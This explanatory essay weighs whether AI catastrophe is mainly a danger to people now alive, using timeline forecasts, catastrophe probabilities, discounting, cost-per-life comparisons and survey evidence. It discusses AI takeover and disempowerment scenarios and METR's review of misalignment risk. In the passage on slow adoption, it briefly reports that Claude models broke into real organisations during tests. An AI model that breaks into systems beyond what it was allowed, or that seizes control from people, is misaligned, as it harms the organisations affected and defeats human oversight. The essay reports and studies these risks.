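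The second premise also has a problem. Carlsmith estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, and mainly had in mind the disempowerment of humanity, which people might survive. If only half of such catastrophes killed the young man, AI's share of his risk would fall to 26%. But Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate of the overall risk by 2070 after first sharing the report, and doubling the conditional risk would raise the share to 58%.

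These inputs are now out of date. Cotra's own median had moved to 2040 by the time Yglesias wrote his column, and arguing for any particular date or probability today requires newer evidence. The comparison with other risks depends less on the exact figures, because a healthy young person in a rich country faces so little risk from everything else that even a few percent from AI would be comparable to all of it. The writer still doubted that self-interest could justify a career in AI safety, since one person's work changes the risk so little, and he thought the calculation probably did not make AI the top priority for people who count only those alive today.

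### The warnings of September 2026

The argument reached a much larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

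Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave one within hours. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current systems low and that his estimate was about future ones.

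Hubinger's sentence contains the first three premises. It gives a period of ten years, a probability of more than 10%, and an outcome in which everybody dies. It is simpler than the 2022 estimate, which combined a timeline with a conditional risk and treated disempowerment as death. If the 23-year-old of 2022 had used 10% instead of 3.7%, AI's share of his risk would have been about 65%, even with no danger after the first decade. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years means roughly 800 million expected deaths among people now living. Hubinger's probability is one researcher's judgement. Zeteo also quotes Jason Wolfe, who has a similar job at OpenAI. He called the pace of development terrifying but said he did not know his probability of literal extinction.

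Neither Coxon nor Hubinger appealed to future generations. They spoke of "us" and "all humans", and readers could follow every step without having heard of longtermism. Critics such as Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that the thread was vague and offered no proof, which is a different objection from saying that its victims were too far in the future to matter.

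In his thread, Coxon also objected on moral grounds to private companies taking such a gamble on everyone's behalf, a complaint that doesn't follow from the four premises. He described colleagues at Anthropic who understood the stakes but kept building because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He considered this hubris, and wanted agreements between laboratories to slow down and perhaps a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. So by his account, people inside one company shared his fear but disagreed with him about what it was right to do. That is evidence against the fifth premise even among people worried about extinction, though their disagreement was partly factual, about how rival companies would behave.

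### Does a death in ten years count for less?

The usual objection to the fourth premise comes from time discounting. One commenter on Alexander's post raised this objection against him. If AI has only a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction within 30 years, the commenter wrote, a longtermist would still consider it one of the most important problems in the world, but this is much less clear for someone who discounts the future at 5% a year.

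A discount has little effect over ten years. At 3% a year, each year's delay divides the weight of a death by 1.03, so a death in ten years counts for 1/1.03¹⁰, or about 74%, of a death today. A 10% risk of catastrophe spread evenly over the decade is equivalent to a risk of about 8.5% today. That difference is small compared with the range of conditional risks in the table above, which runs from 1% to 25%. The discount rate would have to be about 26% a year for a death in ten years to count for only a tenth as much as a death now.

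Over longer periods, the same 3% rate has a much larger effect. It reduces a death in a century to about 5% of its present weight, and a death in 500 years to less than one two-millionth. Discounting is therefore a serious objection to longtermism but a weak one to the argument from short timelines. Even in the commenter's example, the low probability reduces the expected deaths far more than the discount does. One chance in 1,000 of killing eight billion people is eight million expected deaths, and a 5% discount spread over 30 years cuts that roughly in half. The commenter could reduce the figure much more by disputing the one-in-1,000 estimate.

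In the comments on Herd's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguished discounting future events merely because they are in the future from discounting them because they might never happen. The second kind is reasonable, but a forecast of catastrophe such as Hubinger's 10% already includes the chance that it won't happen, so discounting it further for uncertainty counts the same doubt twice.

A better reason to reject strict equality is that someone who dies in ten years will have had ten more years of life than if they had died today. This reason doesn't depend on the date itself. A 30-year-old who could otherwise expect to live to 80 would lose 50 years by dying now and 40 by dying at 40, so the later death is 80% as bad, measured in years lost. The difference is much larger for an 85-year-old, because most people of that age would have died within the decade anyway. Counting years instead of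 deaths therefore gives AI catastrophe somewhat less weight, and puts more of that weight on the young.

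## How likely a catastrophe is within the lifetimes of people now alive

Even if advanced AI arrives soon, the chance that it kills people who are alive today still depends on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe once it exists and how long after its arrival the catastrophe would happen.

Suppose two forecasters expect dangerous AI at the start of 2030, and both give it a 10% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe. The first thinks the catastrophe would come within a year or not at all. The second thinks it could come at any time in the next fifty years, with every year equally likely. Although they agree about the timeline and the conditional risk, the first puts the chance of catastrophe by the start of 2036 at 10%, and the second puts it at 1.2%.

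Few published estimates cover all three quantities. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an online explainer, quotes older figures from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that cover two of them. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of somebody building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The ten-year window limits the delay, but the estimate doesn't include an arrival date. He separately put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, because a takeover might leave most people alive.

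### When advanced AI might arrive

The largest surveys are of AI researchers. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a gap of nearly seventy years suggests that the respondents had no settled view. The survey is also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

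The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, launched with 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It also polls members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events). In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost.

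The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance would reach about 50% in the late 2050s.

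The experts also disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of those made by the heads of AI companies.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects advanced AI much sooner. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence during 2027. That was their most likely single year, and their medians were somewhat later. Since then their dates have moved in both directions:

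- **February 2026.** Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%.
- **April 2026.** Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
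- **August 2026.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines slightly and added new forecasting methods.
- **November 2026.** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down.

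The main reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. The result surprised the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up that large by November.

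A surprise of that size is a reason to doubt the model, the measurement or both. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed the findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argues that people have read too much into them. He thinks extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of the speed-up. He also points out that automating AI research is different from matching experts in every field. People with long timelines usually think matching those experts depends on things a better AI researcher can't quickly supply, such as data from outside computing. METR's study has no bearing on that.

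Google DeepMind's experience also points the other way. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's account of the report, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The two companies may be in different positions, or may have measured different things. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the October report.

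The best public measurements of capability are METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years.

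Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate research. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite horizon would mean coding is fully automated. Progress has also been uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next is probably more like these tasks than like fixing code.

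AI has recently progressed faster than most forecasters expected, which is a reason to lean towards the earlier dates. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert expected the best model at the end of the year to have a time horizon of 3.4 hours by a stricter standard, success on 80% of tasks. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured one model's at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short record, though, and accuracy about next year's models is little evidence that someone can predict a catastrophe.

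### How dangerous forecasters think it would be

AI Impacts also asked its respondents to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, and to divide 100% between five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a page on a prediction market, reproduces the wording. In 2023 the median answer for the worst category was 5%. Because the question is about the long run, someone who expects ruin in 2300 and someone who expects it in 2030 could give the same answer, so the results don't show whether people now alive are in danger.

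LEAP's questions are more useful here because they have dates. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two cases: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

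| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid case assumes about the shortest possible timeline, yet only a tenth of the century's risk falls before 2030 and half falls after 2050, as it does in the slow case. On these figures, rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely without bringing it much closer. Subtracting one median from another is only a rough guide to what any individual expert believes, but the panel clearly expects a long delay.

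In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano and the LEAP experts disagree about much more than timing, since the panel's estimate of 1% by 2030 already assumes very rapid progress.

It is harder to say how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is. A widely repeated figure of 23%, for which the forum post *Introducing LEAP* (2025) is one source, is the experts' forecast of what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick the rapid case as the closest match to events. The institute corrected its report after a critic pointed out that this is not a probability.

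Forecasters usually think extinction is much less likely than a lesser catastrophe. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* cites an earlier exercise in which the median expert gave a 12% chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster's figures were 2% and 0.4%. For someone who cares about the living, the estimates for the lesser catastrophe are more relevant, because a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people.

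In October 2026, METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training that makes models behave well. If that is correct, the present low risk is a poor guide to the next few years, because capability is the factor changing fastest.

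### How many of the victims are alive today

The United Nations' medium projection puts the world's population at about 9.0 billion in 2036. About 1.3 billion of those people will have been born since 2026, and the other 86% are already alive. The share who are alive today falls to about 67% of a population of about 9.7 billion in 2051, and to 40% of about 10.3 billion in 2076. Almost nobody alive today will still be living a century from now.

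The table combines these shares with two made-up forecasts of when dangerous AI arrives, one short and one long. It assumes that the conditional risk is the same whenever the AI arrives, that any catastrophe follows immediately, and that it is equally likely to kill people of every age.

| Years from now | Share of people already alive today | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 60% | 10% |
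| 25 | 67% | 25% | 20% |
| 50 | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| 100 | Under 1% | 5% | 40% |
| **Average share of victims already alive** | | **72%** | **34%** |

On the short forecast, nearly three quarters of the victims would be people now alive, compared with about a third on the long one. The contrast between present and future victims therefore weakens gradually as timelines shorten, and it would return the same way if progress stalled and forecasters moved their dates back. People with different forecasts could reasonably disagree about whether AI catastrophe is mainly a danger to people now alive.

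A delay between the AI's arrival and the catastrophe has the same effect as a later arrival. If the delay is 15 years, the average on the short forecast falls from 72% to about 55%. The result is similar in LEAP's rapid case, where about six in ten of the expected victims are alive today if the risk is spread evenly within each of its three periods. Many of the others would be born after 2050.

Even on the long forecast, people now alive face a serious risk. The forecast gives a 30% chance that dangerous AI arrives within 25 years. If its arrival carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe in that period is 3%, and most people now alive can expect to live that long. Most of the victims could belong to later generations, and the risk to the present one would still be large.

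### What the sceptics dispute

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) after the television presenter Anderson Cooper interviewed Jacob Coxon. Marcus accepts that AI is already doing harm and that many of its risks are real. He also believes that Coxon's former colleagues sincerely fear extinction. But he sees no sign that machines are trying to take over or soon will be. He doesn't think they are superintelligent yet, though he expects they eventually will be.

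Marcus's main objection is that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent machine, even one that wanted to take over, would cause the death of every human being. He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt, but finds its account of the killing weak. He also thinks that people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know very little about how wars work.

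The usual reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. This is a fair answer to someone who rejects every scenario because its details are speculative. But chess has fixed rules and a small board, while killing eight billion scattered people is a practical problem that intelligence alone might not solve. Marcus's argument is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than a smaller catastrophe, and the forecasters in the earlier exercise also judged it less likely.

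Marcus's doubts about extinction are much less reassuring to anyone who is mainly worried about people now alive. In Briefly's 2023 report *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he imagined a route to mass death in which people use AI to disrupt markets, a government mistakenly blames Russia, and the dispute escalates into nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he added. His headline claim, that AI won't kill everyone by 2030, is also compatible with LEAP's forecasts, which give only a 1% chance of a far smaller catastrophe by then even if progress is rapid. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covered the whole of the next decade.

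The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories had to be redesigned around it. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products and adopting them. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can still have little power if people limit what it can reach, monitor it and keep the ability to switch it off. They think society should become more resilient to a range of accidents and misuse instead of planning around a superintelligence that may never exist.

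This view allows for impressive AI to arrive soon, but it implies a longer delay and a lower conditional risk, since people would have years to notice and fix problems. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was unsurprised by METR's finding in November that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he said much more work was needed to understand it. Narayanan co-wrote the paper that launched LEAP, so the panel's slower forecasts came from people who had already encountered the sceptical case.

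The argument from slow adoption works better for harms that depend on adoption, such as a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, than for damage that systems do inside or directly from a laboratory. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations during tests, without any customer having to adopt anything. AI companies also adopt their own tools faster than hospitals or courts do, and an automated researcher would work inside those companies. But the damage from the break-ins was small and people contained it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

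The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", and he offers no rival estimate. He thinks the AI industry has spent years teaching the public to see its products as the work of geniuses, so few journalists question where the frightening numbers come from. He notes that a BBC interviewer could only answer "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton said that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

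Ball is right that knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone an expert on war, disease or politics, all of which affect the conditional risk. But a claim's origin can't show that it is false, and people outside the companies have made estimates too, including LEAP's economists and superforecasters, who have no product to sell. Their figures are much lower than Hubinger's, which supports Ball's suspicion of insiders, but they are not close to zero.

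### Why the median may be the wrong date to plan for

Some people in AI safety argue that nobody should plan around the median date for dangerous AI. They say that if there is a 10% chance it arrives within ten years, preparations should be finished by then, because the harm from being late could be irreversible. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the 10% date was 2027, twenty years before the median.

The principle is sound, but the number is arbitrary. A 10% chance of arrival and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it arrives make a 1% chance of catastrophe. Whether that justifies a particular precaution depends on how much the precaution helps and what its downsides are. Doubling the safety staff of an AI company may be worth it for a very small reduction in risk, whereas halting AI development worldwide would need a stronger case. The early dates in a forecast also have the least evidence behind them.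 Respondents to Bostrom's surveys gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, and it didn't come. That doesn't refute a 10% forecast, but people who hear too many such deadlines may stop taking them seriously.

Planning for the early date also means that more of the people protected are already alive. Someone whose median estimate is 2060 may still support emergency measures against a catastrophe in the next ten years, and about nine in ten of the people those measures would save are alive now.

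## How much priority follows if only living people count

Many people accept that AI catastrophe matters without accepting that it should come before malaria, poverty or discrimination. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when a separate group of 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average. It ranked below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes.

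If only living people count, the simplest common measure for ranking causes is the number of lives a given sum is expected to save.

### Lives saved per dollar

The expected number of lives saved equals the number of people alive multiplied by the cut in extinction risk, measured in percentage points. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% is a cut of one point.

Effective altruists were discussing a calculation of this kind by 2022. With 7.8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 78 million lives in expectation. If the cut costs $234 billion, each life saved costs $3,000, roughly what the best global health charities then needed to save one.

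The world now has about 8.3 billion people, so cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save 83 million lives in expectation. At the same $234 billion, each life would cost about $2,800 to save. Saving lives through global health programmes has become more expensive. *Our Top Charities*, a list of programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives an average of $5,500 per life saved by malaria nets between 2022 and 2024. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) gives a lower figure, about $3,000, for preventive malaria medicine in Nigeria. A one-point cut in extinction risk would save lives for less money than nets if it cost under about $460 billion.

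The population and the price of nets are known fairly well. Nobody knows how much risk a dollar removes, and the answer changes completely with that figure:

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.3 million | $120 |
| 0.01 points | 830,000 | $1,200 |
| 0.001 points | 83,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.0001 points | 8,300 | $120,000 |

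To match malaria nets, $1 billion spent on AI safety has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.0022 percentage points, or one chance in 46,000. Many good studies show that nets prevent deaths, but no experiment could detect such a small change in extinction risk, or even show whether a programme of AI safety research lowered the risk at all, and some of that research may have raised it.

In 2022, effective altruists guessed that different kinds of work on existential risk would cost from about $125 to more than $100,000 per life, a range that covers most of the table. The lowest figure came from a proposal to fund projects that would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points for $100 million. A critic pointed out that somebody's willingness to pay that price is no evidence that such projects exist.

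A donor also needs to know what the next dollar would achieve, since the easiest work usually gets done first. If the first percentage point costs $10 billion and the second costs $100 billion, the cost of saving a life rises from about $120 to about $1,200. Nets also become less cost-effective at a large enough scale. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so a donor with $234 billion to spend on nets would run out of malaria deaths to prevent long before spending it all.

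Two smaller corrections also lower the priority of AI risk. If the catastrophe came in 25 years, only about 6.5 billion of the people alive today would still be alive. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who lose more years of life than the average victim of a worldwide catastrophe would. Together these corrections might halve the value of reducing the risk, which is a small change compared with the thousandfold range in the table.

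The formula counts only deaths, so it can't compare AI catastrophe with a welfare system that wrongly stops payments to a minority.

### What a government would pay

Governments use a more generous test, based on what citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. If people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of around $10 million. This is nearly 2,000 times what it costs to save a life with nets, so a programme can easily pass a government's test and still be a poor choice for a donor.

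Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this test to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion and cuts the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
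2. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.
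5. Americans who were already alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the years of life saved. Their share is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

None of these figures includes any value for the generations that a catastrophe would prevent from existing, and the last also excludes Americans born after 2025. Most of the inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. If they also use a higher value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

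The estimated cut in risk is the weakest step in the argument. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a vast number of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. This is plausible, but it is a judgement and applies mostly to pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise. On their cautious figures, and counting only living Americans, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 0.002 percentage points.

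The package does worse by a donor's standard. Cutting the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million expected lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. With the more optimistic cut of 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000, still about three times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. An American government might reasonably buy the package anyway, because it has a duty to protect its own citizens, which the nets don't do.

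In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers only AI. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death.

In Jones's model, a society divides its income between consumption and reducing a single AI risk that arrives at the end of the period. It should increase safety spending until another dollar would do as much good if spent on consumption. The right amount depends on the size of the risk, how much of it spending can remove, and how much people value the rest of their lives.

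In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year if future generations are given no value. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. He also ran ten million simulations with varied inputs. When only living people counted, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it.

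These percentages look much too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000, and in the model it lowers their risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures income by the decade but the value of remaining life in years of consumption. With both in the same units, the main case justifies no spending, and the 15.8% figure would be right only if the risk were 10% instead of 1%. The simulations have the same problem.

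Jones's more modest conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile in most cases, is easier to defend. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years, this would cost each American about $8,600, which is worthwhile if it reduces their risk of death by about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly a tenth of a 1% risk. Whether $3 trillion would reduce the risk that much is as uncertain as what $1 billion would achieve.

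Both calculations also leave out the lives that advanced AI might save, which Nick Bostrom includes in his model of when to build superintelligence.

### Does putting AI first require future people?

Shulman and Thornley think governments don't need longtermism and shouldn't use it. If losing all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad morally, almost any sacrifice by the living is worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. They expect that a government acting on this view would cut pensions and medical care, and that voters would remove it from office. Some longtermists reply that milder versions of their view don't demand such sacrifices, but those versions also don't specify how much a government should spend.

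Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of what longtermists want, because the best measures are cheap and later ones would partly prevent the same catastrophes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection could halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would cut the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the second would cut it by only another 0.25.

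Several effective altruists accepted this argument for governments in 2022 but rejected it for donors and people choosing careers, who can pick the most effective cause anywhere. One comparison found that the costs of saving a living person through malaria nets, work on existential risk and the prevention of nuclear war were within a factor of about 100 of one another. The figures were too rough to justify ranking existential risk far above the other causes. The critics concluded that anyone who did so was probably relying on the value of future people, and should say so when recruiting others. They also found it suspicious that two such different moral views would recommend the same work.

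Concern for animals complicates the comparison further. By one rough estimate, campaigns for better treatment of farmed chickens do about ten times as much good per dollar as nets. But farmed chickens live two years at most, so nearly all the birds a campaign helps have not hatched when it begins. Someone who counts only creatures that already exist would have to ignore those birds.

One reply was that hardly anyone chooses causes by this calculation. Most people who can help prevent the deaths of everyone they love will not first compare the cost with the cost of improving cages for hens.

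The experiments by Coleman and colleagues partly support this. Their median American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it became the top priority. In another experiment, they first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing that became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but these participants didn't prioritize extinction over healthcare, education and other current issues any more than a control group did. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences also had no effect on priorities.

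If AI ethics researchers think about priorities in the same way, agreeing on a forecast would not by itself change what they work on. But these were online samples of the general public, who may never have considered the question.

Another reply was that reducing existential risk can compete with bed nets if people care even a little about the future. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, each living person saved costs $12,000, a little over twice what it costs to save a life with nets. Valuing all future generations combined at 1.2 times the present one would close that gap, and people who care about their grandchildren may already do so. A supporter of this reply nevertheless thought that making existential risk the top priority would require valuing the future at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present, because growing budgets would soon use up the cheapest opportunities.

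Work on catastrophic risks can also prevent smaller disasters, a benefit that isn't counted in the formula. Shulman and Thornley argue that their pandemic measures would be worth the money even if they only made outbreaks like COVID-19 less common. Something similar could be true of AI, since better containment might have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. But this benefit depends on the measure, and abstract research on superintelligence may provide much less of it.

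### The difference between 99% and everyone

Counting only living people also implies a controversial view of how bad extinction is. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the smaller war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and the larger one would kill another 83 million. On this view, the difference between peace and the smaller war is therefore 99 times as bad as the difference between the smaller war and extinction.

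Parfit expected most people to agree that the first step is worse, but he thought the second was much worse. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction could prevent nearly all of human history.

A critic of longtermism could still think extinction is far worse than the death toll suggests, for reasons other than the total happiness of future people. Parfit notes that someone who cares little about the sum of happiness might still mourn the science, art and moral progress that extinction would prevent. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, adds that human diversity and people's capacity to care for one another make a world with humans richer than one without them, even without further progress.

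Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested what people actually think. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the death toll in the middle case from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which step was worse. The table gives the share who chose the step from 80% to 100%:

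| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a near-perfect world | 77% | 67% |

Most people therefore start close to the view that only living people count. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people focus on the victims and forget about the long term. The zebra version supports the first part of that explanation, since people presumably feel less for zebras. The sterilisation version supports it less reliably, because its result in the American sample was not clearly different from the ordinary version's.

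Reminding people that humanity could have a long future made many more of them regard extinction as uniquely bad, but that claim is most of Parfit's argument. The results show that people find the argument persuasive when they hear it, but not that it is correct or that people would give up much to act on it.

Schubert and colleagues also surveyed people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the plain version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 thought the last step was worse. The sample is tiny and came from effective altruist mailing lists and groups. Still, the result suggests that people who work on existential risk often care about the long-term future, even when the danger to living people would be reason enough for the work.

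### Losing control without losing lives

The case for priority based only on living people is weakest for existential catastrophes that people survive. *X-risk as a focus for neartermism*, a forum post that argues for separating existential risk from longtermism, quotes Shulman's claim that if the risk of extinction this century is one in six, the United States should pay up to $2.2 trillion to reduce it by 1%. A 1% cut in a one-in-six risk is about 0.17 percentage points, or 550,000 expected American lives, valued at $4 million each. But the one-in-six estimate, from the philosopher Toby Ord, is for existential catastrophe, which some people could survive, so fewer lives are at stake than the calculation assumes.

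In the extreme case, AI systems take over every government and company in 2035 without killing anyone. They give everyone a comfortable income, but no human decision can ever again change how society runs. The formula gives a loss of zero lives for this case.

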